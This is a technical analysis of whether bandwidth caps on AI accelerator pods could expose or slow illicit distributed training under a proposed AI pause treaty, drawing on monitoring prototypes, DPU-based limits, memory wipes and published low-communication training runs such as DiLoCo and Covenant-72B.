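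A declared data center could therefore have links far faster than 25 Gb/s without breaking this rule. A limit of 25 Gb/s would be weak if it were enforced as a cap on each pod. R1's gradient would cross the pod's boundary in about 7 minutes, so even an operator who did not adapt would face only a 44-fold slowdown.

MIRI, the institute behind the draft, explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that it chose a speed slower than AI hardware links but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. Small clusters seemed safe because, by Scher and colleagues' calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> operations at which the draft prohibits training.

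This left a loophole, since an evader could spread a run over many small clusters connected by ordinary internet. Rahman estimates that two clusters of 16 H100s, with hardware costing $1.6 million, could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations over a 100 Mb/s (12.5 MB/s) connection, 250 times slower than the figure in the draft. The draft already covered chips networked for the same task, but inspectors who found one cluster might not be able to prove it was part of a larger run.

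MIRI responded by changing the definition of a covered cluster instead of lowering the bandwidth limit. The earlier definition, in *Article II* of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, counted only computing power. The revised one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that with this change, an evader would face nearly double the costs and need five times as many sites.

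Rahman considers bandwidth caps impractical against hidden clusters because governments could not audit every broadband customer or cut household internet speeds far enough. This objection is weaker for declared data centers, where inspectors know which links to restrict and can set limits well below household speeds.

### What raises the lower bound

Images take up far more data than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, image generation on one small server reached nearly 700 KB/s at one request every two seconds. That implies about 1.4 MB per image, the same as 700,000 tokens of text at two bytes each. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s, one image would occupy a pod's outgoing link for about 11 seconds.

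Video does not necessarily need more bandwidth than images, even though the files can be larger. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that generating short videos took so much computation that the server sent less data overall than when generating images. A cap should therefore allow for the bytes a pod produces per second, which faster video models would increase.

Long contexts raise incoming traffic. If an AI agent has built up a history of 100,000 tokens and its next request goes to the same pod, the pod may still have the history in its KV cache and need only the new text. Lucid Computing's design sends requests to pods at random to make coordinated training harder, so the whole history must be sent with every request. At two bytes per token, the history is 200 KB, and a pod capped at 125 KB/s could accept fewer than 40 such requests a minute. However, the pod's computing power limits how much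 text it can read, so long contexts alone would not push traffic above the 5 or 6 MB/s that Lucid Computing allows for text.

Separate caps on incoming and outgoing data would reduce the conflict with images. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model could accept many kinds of input and still produce only text. Lucid Computing estimates that text leaves a pod at 1 to 2 MB/s, so an outgoing cap of 4 MB/s would leave ample room. The limit on incoming data could stay at 125 MB/s. A pod in a training run must both send and receive gradients, so the outgoing cap would lengthen one R1 synchronization from 3 hours to nearly 4 days. Separate caps would not help a service that generates images.

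Any of these caps would also need an exception for loading a model. Instead of Scher and Thiergart's periodic full-speed windows, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest routing the model through a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the model is approved and then send it to the pod at full speed. This would prevent an operator from passing off gradients as a new model.

### Longer runs and more chips

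An operator can respond to a cap by training for longer, but if hardware, software and budgets keep improving, a slow run will eventually fall behind one that starts later with better resources. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run, in years, as one divided by the sum of the three yearly growth rates. That is about 4.5 months at current rates. If an agreement slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, the longest worthwhile run would be 740 days, or about 24 months.

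The 28-day R1 run could therefore take up to about five times as long today and 26 times as long under such an agreement. An agreement that slowed AI progress would give evaders more time, so the cap would have to be lower to have the same effect. A 100-fold slowdown would make the run too long in either case unless the operator also added chips.

Adding chips helps much less under a severe bandwidth cap than under a mild one, because each pod must still send the whole gradient however many pods there are. At 268 GB/s, a mild cap for a 72-GPU pod, each training step for R1 takes 15 seconds, of which 10 are spent computing and 5 sending the gradient. Doubling the number of pods while keeping the same batch halves the computing time, which brings the step back to 10 seconds, its length without the cap. At 125 MB/s, a step takes 3 hours, and doubling the pods still saves only 5 seconds.

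The operator could instead give the chips more data to process between synchronizations. Each batch would need about 68 billion tokens to keep the chips busy for 3 hours, so a 15-trillion-token dataset would run out after about 220 updates. Returns diminish sharply once batches exceed what Epoch AI calls the critical batch size. Epoch AI estimates a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens and reports that it grows with roughly the square root of the dataset size. The critical size for 15 trillion tokens would then be about 95 million, not much more than the 63 million DeepSeek already used.

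Low-communication training gets around this by letting each copy update itself many times between synchronizations. Rahman simulated the cheapest way to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations with such methods, using clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s:

| Bandwidth per cluster | Clusters | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mb/s (37.5 MB/s) | 23 | $18.6 million |
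| 100 Mb/s (12.5 MB/s) | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s (3.75 MB/s) | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s (1.25 MB/s) | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Reducing bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s makes the hardware about 2.4 times as expensive. The next tenfold reduction makes it about 90 times as expensive, and by these figures the chips would then compute only about one percent of the time. The exact costs are uncertain, especially in the bottom row, because Rahman based the simulation on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. But the pattern suggests a cap at household internet speeds would mostly add to an evader's costs, while one near 1 MB/s could make the run impractical.

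Even a 100-fold slowdown might not stop an operator with enough chips. Lucid Computing considers a run of about 10<sup>27</sup> operations that would take 69 million GPU-hours without a cap. With 720,000 GPUs, the run would take about 4 years at a 370-fold slowdown and 1.5 years at 140-fold. At 100-fold it would take just over a year, well within Rahman's 740 days. Lucid Computing argues that diverting so many chips would be very hard to hide, so at a 100-fold slowdown the agreement would also depend on inspectors noticing that the chips had stopped serving users.

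## Measurements from prototypes and from production inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the gap between training and inference traffic on real hardware. Their cluster had four GPUs, while production services often run one model on dozens of chips across many servers. The experiment is therefore a better test of the basic idea than of any particular limit or pod size.

### The A100 experiment

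The cluster had two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The GPUs inside a server exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s because they had no NVLink. A single 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link joined the servers, so each server was in effect a pod, with the link as its boundary.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B; a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral | 2–3 GB/s |
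| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, otherwise none |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s, with brief spikes |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Less than images |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Whether the model was standard or a mixture of experts made little difference. Both training runs fine-tuned existing models, but the servers still had to exchange gradients at every step, as they would when training a new model.

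Two features of the setup widened the gap between training and inference. The training runs split each model's parameters across all four GPUs, so the servers exchanged parameters as well as gradients. An operator who kept a full copy of the model in each server would have sent about a third less data. The inference load was also light, with one request every two seconds in the comparison of text, images and video. The 72-GPU pod in the DeepSeek-R1 calculation would need about 140 times the bandwidth that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for text. Changing either feature would still leave a large gap for an operator who trains in the ordinary way.

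The inference tests leave out much of what a production service does. Each model fitted on one or two GPUs, so no traffic between parts of a model crossed the link between servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not account for KV caching, which can produce far larger transfers than text. They measured only requests and answers, which is the traffic that would still cross the pod's boundary if an operator could keep everything else inside.

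### What the alerts caught

A small program on each server read the network counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour, because the first could miss data an operator sent between two readings. At the link's full speed, a 16 GB gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model would take only 1.3 seconds to send, but it would still count toward the hourly total.

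The hourly alert is also the stricter of the two over long periods, because 2 GB an hour averages only 0.56 MB/s. An image service that sent 700 KB/s for a full hour would send 2.5 GB and set off a false alarm, even though it never exceeded 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend tailoring limits to the requests a cluster handles, and the hourly total seems to need this as much as the rate does.

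One experiment imitated an evader by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, a form of low-communication training. Each server trained its own copy of the model and synchronized with the others every 500 steps. This cut total traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The run still set off the alert, because each synchronization caused a spike of hundreds of megabytes per second.

This evader made no effort to hide the spikes. If the graph shows five-minute averages, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's usually do, each spike carried 45 to 60 GB, and the run probably synchronized only two or three times. An operator could instead send a 16 GB update at a steady 0.5 MB/s, which would take about nine hours and trigger neither alert. The copies could keep training during the transfer, but they would be using older information about each other.

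All of these results come from alerts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no run with that limit enforced. For ordinary training, the conclusion follows from arithmetic. Sending a 16 GB gradient at 1 MB/s takes 4.4 hours, so 400 steps, the length of their first training test, would take more than 70 days.

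The DiLoCo run, by contrast, would need those 4.4 hours only once every 500 steps. If each step took 10 seconds, the copies would compute for 83 minutes between synchronizations, and the cap would slow the run only about fourfold. On the same schedule, a model the size of R1 would need 15.5 days of sending after every 83 minutes of computing, a slowdown of about 270-fold. The experiment therefore shows that an alert can catch a careless low-communication run of a small model, but not that a cap at the same level would stop one.

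Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitor "trivially spoofable" because the prover's machines run it and report its results. It also covered only the main network card and PCIe, while a complete monitor would also have to cover every other card and the management network. They estimate that engineers could deploy simple software of this kind in a couple of person-weeks.

More demanding tests are planned. Nobody has yet built or attacked Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design, but the company is working on a prototype. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's testbed, a set of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the failures as well as the successes. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, one target is to detect network traffic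 above approved thresholds.

### Limiting traffic with a DPU

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype that enforces the limit outside the server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 the prototype used DPUs to limit bandwidth at the level of a tray, one of the slim servers that make up a rack. They consider the work a success and a sign that interconnect limits are practical. They give no data rates and mention no attempts to defeat the limit, so the prototype is stronger evidence that a DPU can enforce a limit than of how low or secure that limit can be.

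How much a DPU can limit depends on which traffic passes through it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes three kinds of network in an AI data center. The ordinary Ethernet network carries prompts, answers and management commands. The storage network carries training data and model weights. The compute network carries gradients and other intermediate results between accelerators. Some operators keep the three physically separate, while others combine the first two.

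In a GB300 rack, the DPUs carry only the first two. NVIDIA's *Node Configurations* lists four separate compute-network cards per tray, which an operator would also have to disconnect or limit.

Disconnecting the compute network would achieve very little unless the DPUs were limited too. NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* gives each DPU's total bandwidth as about 480 Gb/s (60 GB/s), even though it has two 400 Gb/s ports. The 18 DPUs in a rack could therefore carry about 1.08 TB/s together. R1's gradient would leave the rack in 1.2 seconds, slowing a 10-second training step by only 12 percent. A cap of 125 MB/s for the whole rack would limit each DPU to an average of about 7 MB/s, roughly 1/9,000 of its capacity.

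NVIDIA's next generation of equipment could control both kinds of traffic through one system. NVIDIA describes a system called Astra in which the DPU sets network rules and the compute-network cards enforce them, without relying on the server they are plugged into. NVIDIA built it so that cloud companies could keep their customers' traffic separate. In a verification system, the cloud company would be the prover, so the verifier would need to hold the controls instead. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes a similar division in the Helios rack, with a DPU for outside traffic and a different card for traffic between racks, so a DPU-based limit would also miss the traffic between racks there.

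Limiting traffic also takes much less processing than recording it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether the DPU in these racks could compute a short digital fingerprint of everything that crosses a link, which a verifier could later compare with the prover's records. The DPU's fastest method leveled off at 162 Gb/s (20 GB/s), so Amodo Design ruled out the DPU for a 400 Gb/s link. But a pod capped at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) would use less than one percent of that capacity, so the same card could probably fingerprint all the traffic it lets through.

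Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to make it harder for a thief to copy a large model out of the company's systems. An AI company can therefore operate with such a limit, but a limit designed to stop theft does not have to restrict traffic between groups of chips inside the same data center.

### How many chips serve one model

The smallest pod that could serve a large model depends first on memory. R1's parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. A cap around each server would therefore prevent that hardware from serving R1 without further compression. The pod would have to include at least two servers, with fast scale-out links between them.

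Production services often use many more chips than the minimum. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that inference clusters often use dozens of GPUs across many servers, citing DeepSeek's account of its own serving system. They estimate that, across training and inference, dozens to low hundreds of accelerators work closely on one model. When a mixture-of-experts model is spread this widely, each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory for users' requests.

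A 72-GPU rack could cover the lower part of that range. Lucid Computing's six-trillion-parameter model would take up 6 TB of the 13.5 TB of accelerator memory in a GB200 rack, leaving about 7 TB for KV caches and other working data. Lucid Computing estimates that the rack could serve more than 1,000 requests at once and generate about 100,000 tokens per second.

An operator who now runs one copy of a model on a hundred or more GPUs would have to rearrange the service to fit it into a rack. The model itself would probably fit, but each chip might handle fewer requests. None of the prototype tests measured this loss, and it would be one of the more useful things to test next because operators will compare it with the cost of making pods larger.

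Larger pods would hamper inference less but would also allow more training inside each pod. Lucid Computing proposes giving a pod only the memory, storage and bandwidth it needs to serve the largest permitted model efficiently. Training needs much more memory than inference, so a tightly sized pod can't hold the training state of the model it serves. At 8 bytes per parameter, a figure Lucid Computing chose to favor the evader, training the six-trillion-parameter model would need 48 TB, or four racks. But just one of those racks has enough memory to train R1, so a pod sized for the largest permitted model would always leave room to train smaller ones.

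### Services that a cap would disrupt

The table shows how the 1 MB/s limit from the A100 experiment and Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s limit would affect different kinds of traffic at the boundary of a 72-GPU pod. The first three rows use Lucid Computing's estimates for a pod at full load. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Search services use them to find related documents. The cache row uses the size of Llama 3 70B's KV cache.

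| Traffic | Amount | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 1–2 MB/s | 50–100 percent of full load | Fits |
| Embeddings | About 10 MB/s | 10 percent of full load | Fits |
| Requests full of images | 30–60 MB/s | 2–3 percent of full load | Fits |
| Moving the cache for a 10,000-token prompt | 3.2 GB | 53 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Loading a six-trillion-parameter model | 6 TB | 69 days | 13 hours |

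The higher cap allows enough bandwidth for every kind of request, but not for moving KV caches between pods. That would rule out running prefill in one pod and decode in another, as well as some newer ways of reusing earlier computation. For example, NVIDIA offers software that shares KV caches across computing and storage machines, so that a model doesn't have to reprocess a long document or an AI agent's history. Under a cap, this sharing would work only among machines in the same pod.

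In many cases the pod could reprocess the text instead of bringing in the cache. At Lucid Computing's estimate of 450,000 tokens per second, a rack would process 10,000 tokens in about 0.02 seconds, compared with the 26 seconds needed to bring in a cache of several gigabytes. The extra computation would be small for a single question.

Lucid Computing's random routing could greatly increase the computation that AI agents need. Suppose an agent completes a task in 50 steps while its history grows evenly to 100,000 tokens. If every step goes to the pod that holds the cache, the model processes each token once, or 100,000 in total. If every step goes to a new pod, as it would with random routing, the model processes about 2.5 million. Lucid Computing expects a compliant operator not to notice its cap, and the bandwidth figures support that, but an operator with many agents would notice the random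 routing. A cap without random routing would avoid most of the extra processing.

Agents would also need a different software layout. In Lucid Computing's design, a pod may only receive requests and return answers, so the model cannot browse the web or run code from inside it. Instead, the model would send out a short instruction, a separate machine would run the search or program, and the result would come back as a new request. Lucid Computing expects developers to manage this with modest changes, but expects more trouble for work that needs direct access to a database, for interactive debugging and for research code that changes often.

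A bandwidth cap may harm research most. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a significant share of AI computing goes to experiments rather than final training runs or services for users, and that companies also use AI chips for other work, such as weather simulation. They tested none of these workloads. An agreement could exempt some chips from the cap for such work, but inspectors would then have to monitor those chips in another way.

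### Loading model weights

Every inference service exceeds the limit at least once, when it loads its model. In the A100 experiment, loading pushed traffic far above the 1 MB/s limit before the first request arrived. Llama 2 70B is 140 GB, so it would take 39 hours to load at that rate. Loading it within an hour would produce 70 times the traffic that triggers the hourly alert.

The size of the problem depends on the cap. At 125 MB/s, Lucid Computing's six-trillion-parameter model would load in 13 hours without any exception to the cap, and all pods could load at the same time because each has its own limit. An operator who replaces models every few months could tolerate that delay, but it would be more of a burden after a breakdown. Lucid Computing's example pod has 4 TB of fast storage, too little to hold the 6 TB model, so a pod that lost power would have to load the model over the network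 again and would be out of service for most of a day.

Lower caps would need an exception for loading models. Besides the trusted server, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the verifier could check total traffic over a long period or allow occasional bursts. A hidden training run could use either allowance to send its updates, as it could with Scher and Thiergart's full-speed windows, whereas the trusted server would let only approved models through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that loading moves data in only one direction, so the fast path could be limited to incoming data.

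The rack's layout complicates a one-way path. In a GB300 tray, model weights arrive through the same DPU as users' requests, so the DPU would have to identify the trusted server's traffic and apply a different limit to it. A separate cable from the trusted server would be easier to inspect, but it would add another connection for the verifier to guard.

An operator could load an approved model into a pod that was secretly training another one. To guard against this, a verifier could require the operator to erase the pod's memory before each load. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method that doesn't require trust in the operator's hardware. The operator fills the memory with values calculated from a random seed, and the verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen places. The operator has too little time to recalculate them, so correct answers show that the memory held those values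 and nothing else.

Before a wipe, an evader would have to save the hidden run's progress outside the pod. R1's 10.7 TB training state would take about 24 hours to move out at 125 MB/s. Saving only the parameters would take about 3 hours, but the evader would lose the optimizer's values and need another 3 hours to bring the parameters back.

Based on tests with H200 GPUs, Amodo Design estimates that wiping a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes if the tray had no disks. A daily wipe would take up about 3 percent of the pod's time. All the trays in a rack would have to be wiped together, because otherwise the operator could move data from one tray to another during the wipe.

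Disks make the process far slower. The drive that Amodo Design tested was advertised at 4,000 MB/s for writing, but slowed sharply after writing about 12 GB and averaged around 160 MB/s. At that rate, a system with 15 TB of storage would need more than 24 hours, which rules out a daily wipe. Amodo Design plans to study whether drives can be wiped in parallel and whether data centers could keep storage outside the trays. Moving the storage out would make wipes practical, but every restart would then depend on the fast loading path.

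## Published training runs over slow links

The largest slowdowns in the DeepSeek-R1 example apply to an operator who sends a full gradient out of every pod at every step. Machine-learning researchers have spent years finding ways to avoid this, mainly so that one training run can use chips in different places. Their experiments are useful evidence about bandwidth caps because each site usually resembled a pod, with a whole copy of the model on closely connected chips and only a slow link to the other sites.

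The published methods that send the least data cut traffic about 2,000-fold compared with sending a 16-bit gradient at every step. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a reduction five times as large. A 2,000-fold reduction would be enough to defeat Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, but probably not a cap near 1 MB/s.

### Hundreds of steps between synchronizations

Researchers have known for decades that copies of a model can train separately and average their parameters from time to time. DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2023, adapted the idea to language models. One round works like this:

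1. Every copy starts from the same parameters.
2. Each copy trains on its own data for a set number of "inner steps" without contacting the others.
3. Each copy subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with. The result is the pseudo-gradient, the accumulated change over all the inner steps.
4. The copies average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the starting parameters.
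5. Every copy adopts the updated parameters and begins the next round.

A pseudo-gradient has one value per parameter, no matter how many steps it covers, so synchronizing every 500 steps cuts traffic 500-fold compared with synchronizing every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of performance.

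The second optimizer matters because plain averaging works noticeably worse. The optimizer uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with eight copies of a 512-million-parameter model that synchronized every 15 steps. The final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.69 for ordinary training, 2.76 for DiLoCo, and 2.87 for DiLoCo without momentum.

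### Sending while training continues

In plain DiLoCo, the copies stop and wait while they exchange pseudo-gradients. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the waiting. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronized each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, one fragment synchronizes at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. While a fragment is in transit, the copies keep training, and they merge the averaged version into their own parameters when it arrives.

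They also cut each value in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits. With 100 inner steps, the whole method sent 400 times less data than ordinary training. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, they give these figures for a link of 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s), the same speed as Lucid Computing's cap:

| Method | Data exchanged | Time with unlimited bandwidth | Time at 125 MB/s | Final loss |
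|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 441 TB | 40 minutes | 109 hours | 2.67 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1.1 TB | 40 minutes | 53 minutes | 2.66 |

The cap would slow ordinary training of this small model about 160-fold and Streaming DiLoCo by about a third. However, most of these experiments used only two copies of the model, which is the easiest case.

Overlap can hide only a limited delay, because the copies drift apart while they wait for the average. Douillard and colleagues saw little harm from delays of up to 10 steps and recommend no more than 5. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged within about 900 steps when communication overlapped with computation and the model was not divided into fragments. At the low bandwidths the paper targets, five steps of overlap also saved almost no time, because sending an update took much longer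 than five steps.

Synchronizing the model in fragments also reduces the accelerator memory needed. DiLoCo must store the starting parameters and the second optimizer's momentum, which at four bytes per value would add 5.4 TB to R1's training state of 10.7 TB. The total would exceed the 13.8 TB of accelerator memory in a GB200 rack. With fragments, the chips need these extra values only for the fragment they are synchronizing, and the rest can stay in the servers' ordinary memory.

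Streaming would also remove the spikes that revealed the DiLoCo run in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. If an operator sent 4-bit fragments of the same 8-billion-parameter model evenly over 500 ten-second steps, the traffic would average 0.8 MB/s. That is too little to trigger the 1 MB/s alert, and a hard cap at 1 MB/s would barely slow the run. The hourly total of 2.9 GB would still trigger the 2 GB alert.

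### Smaller updates

Four bits per value seems close to the limit for simple rounding. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared several precisions in a 2-billion-parameter model. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but reducing it to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent and ruined the model.

Error feedback allows much stronger compression. Each copy keeps a record of whatever the compression left out and adds it to the next update, so the information is delayed instead of lost. SparseLoCo, a method from Sarfi and colleagues, combines error feedback with sparsification (sending only the largest values) and uses the error record in place of DiLoCo's momentum. With error feedback, 2-bit values worked as well as 32-bit ones.

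Covenant-72B, the largest run to use SparseLoCo, shows how the savings add up. The method divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values in each block. Every value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

- full update: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits per block
- compressed update: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits per block

The ratio is about 146, or 73 when compared with the 16-bit gradients in the R1 example. The copies also synchronized only every 30 steps, so the amount each one sent fell about 2,200-fold in total.

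Sarfi and colleagues found that copies that synchronize less often need to send a larger share of each update, presumably because a longer stretch of training changes more of the model. An operator therefore can't multiply the savings from this compression by the savings from 500 inner steps. With eight copies of the 512-million-parameter model, sending about 3 percent of the values worked best with 15 inner steps, and 25 percent worked best with 100. With 250 inner steps and twice as much data, 50 percent worked best, and sending only 3 percent raised the loss from 2.73 to 2.97.

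Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold allowance combines the savings from sending smaller updates and sending them less often. Each saving is plausible separately, but the published results suggest that they interfere with each other. This is a reason to doubt that the allowance describes current methods, though it is more reasonable as a safety margin against future ones.

### Splitting the layers between sites

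All of these methods need a full copy of the model at each site. Pipeline parallelism avoids that, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results for every token. SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023) used pipeline parallelism on unreliable machines with slow connections. Several machines hold each group of layers, and the system sends more work to the faster ones and reroutes it when one drops out. As a model gets wider, computation per token grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows only linearly, so wider models spend a smaller share of their time on communication.

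Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, built on SWARM. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model processing a 4,096-token sequence. Each group of layers must pass 67 MB to the next, which takes about 5 seconds at 12.5 MB/s (100 Mb/s). Pluralis changed the model's design so that the output of every layer stays within the same small set of dimensions. A machine can then send a much shorter list of numbers, from which the next machine can reconstruct the full output. This cuts traffic up to 100-fold, reducing the transfer time to about 0.05 seconds.

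Machines that hold the same layers must also average their gradients. Pluralis compressed the gradients 64-fold by approximating each large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller ones. The averaging often failed as participants joined and left, and in some rounds a machine averaged only a tenth of its values. To keep their copies of the layers from diverging, the machines also averaged a small part of their parameters after every five updates.

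Scher and Thiergart considered compressing pipeline traffic a hundredfold, and Pluralis has now demonstrated about that much compression. This would reduce Scher and Thiergart's figure of 10 KB per token to 100 bytes. A pod in the middle of a pipeline sends results forward and gradients back, so it would send 200 bytes per token. One pipeline could then process 15 trillion tokens in about nine months at 125 MB/s, but would take 95 years at 1 MB/s. An operator could run many pipelines in parallel, but would then also have to synchronize them. DiLoCo is simpler when a pod can hold the whole model, so pipelines matter most for models that exceed a pod's memory.

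### The main runs

The table compares four runs that used these methods. The computation figures use the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Operations | Link between sites | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Roughly 20–40 MB/s, inferred from transfer times | Below Llama 2 7B on seven tests |
| Pluralis (2025) | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Often below 12.5 MB/s (100 Mb/s) | Loss close to that of a centralized run |
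| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Stated as 14 MB/s out and 63 MB/s in | Similar to older models of its size |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | 250–625 MB/s (2–5 Gb/s) | Matched ordinary training in separate tests up to 9 billion parameters |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using plain DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates, on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the servers computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 8.3 minutes, so synchronizing took up 18 percent of their time. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven tests in that paper, but Llama 2 7B had trained on twice as many tokens. Epoch AI considers INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a conventional model from the same period that used a similar amount of computation.

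Pluralis's run used much less computation, though it had 303 active participants and lasted more than three weeks. It processed 36 billion tokens, about a quarter of what researchers usually consider efficient for a model of that size. The run shows that compressed pipelines can work over home internet connections, but it provides little evidence about whether the quality would hold up through a full-length run.

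Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence on scale. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs, enough to hold a full copy of the model, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates through a cloud storage service for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that its developers trained in an ordinary cluster on somewhat more data. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent against 65.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 80.6 against 82.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data, and Covenant-72B finished its training on higher-quality text. Participation in the run was lower than planned, and when progress stalled late in the run,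 the team had to reduce the size of the updates.

The stated link speeds are hard to reconcile with the compression. At 896 bits per block, one update for this model is about 2 GB, but a 14 MB/s link carries only about 1 GB in 70 seconds. Each participant also downloaded the others' updates, up to 38 GB in a full round, which would take about 10 minutes at 63 MB/s. Either the connections were faster than stated or the updates were smaller. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that the training method works at this size, but weaker evidence of how much bandwidth it needs. Even at 2 GB per update, a cap of 125 MB/s would add only about 5 minutes to each 20-minute round.

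Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo lets the copies work even more independently. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever copies are ready, averages them and sends the result back, so a slow or broken copy doesn't hold up the rest. The program runs on ordinary processors, without AI chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided the model into 24 fragments of similar size and sent one at each step, which keeps the traffic almost constant.

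*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test on a 12-billion-parameter model, with eight copies spread across four US regions and links of 250 to 625 MB/s (2 to 5 Gb/s). The run was about as fast as one with all the copies in a single data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The researchers call the comparison with conventional synchronization "somewhat contrived", because a company planning an ordinary run across those sites would have arranged for more bandwidth.

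The results for the 12-billion-parameter run concern speed. The best evidence on quality comes from a 5-billion-parameter model that the team trained on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for a model trained the ordinary way. After further training to follow instructions, it did better than the ordinary model in mathematics and slightly worse on a harder knowledge test.

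A system that tolerates missing copies would also suit an operator hiding a run from inspectors, because if inspectors took one pod offline, the others could continue. To rejoin, that pod would need a fresh copy of the training state, which would take about a day to transfer at 125 MB/s for a model the size of R1.

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative training run over the internet, and Sarfi and colleagues still described it that way when they revised their paper in July 2026. The run used about half of the 10<sup>24</sup> operations at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. AI companies may have gone further without publishing, since they already train across several data centers and have good reason to keep their best methods private.

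### The cost of more copies

Quality falls as the number of copies rises, because each copy trains on a smaller share of the data between synchronizations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this for models of different sizes, with 30 inner steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same amount of data.

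| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. This makes bandwidth caps look less effective, because the main targets of an agreement would be models far larger than any in the table.

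Small differences in loss can still represent a lot of computation. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their own data gives a factor closer to nine. Both figures are long extrapolations, and neither accounts for the smaller penalty for large models. But 10,000 copies is realistic for a large evader, since the 720,000 GPUs in Lucid Computing's example would fill 10,000 racks.

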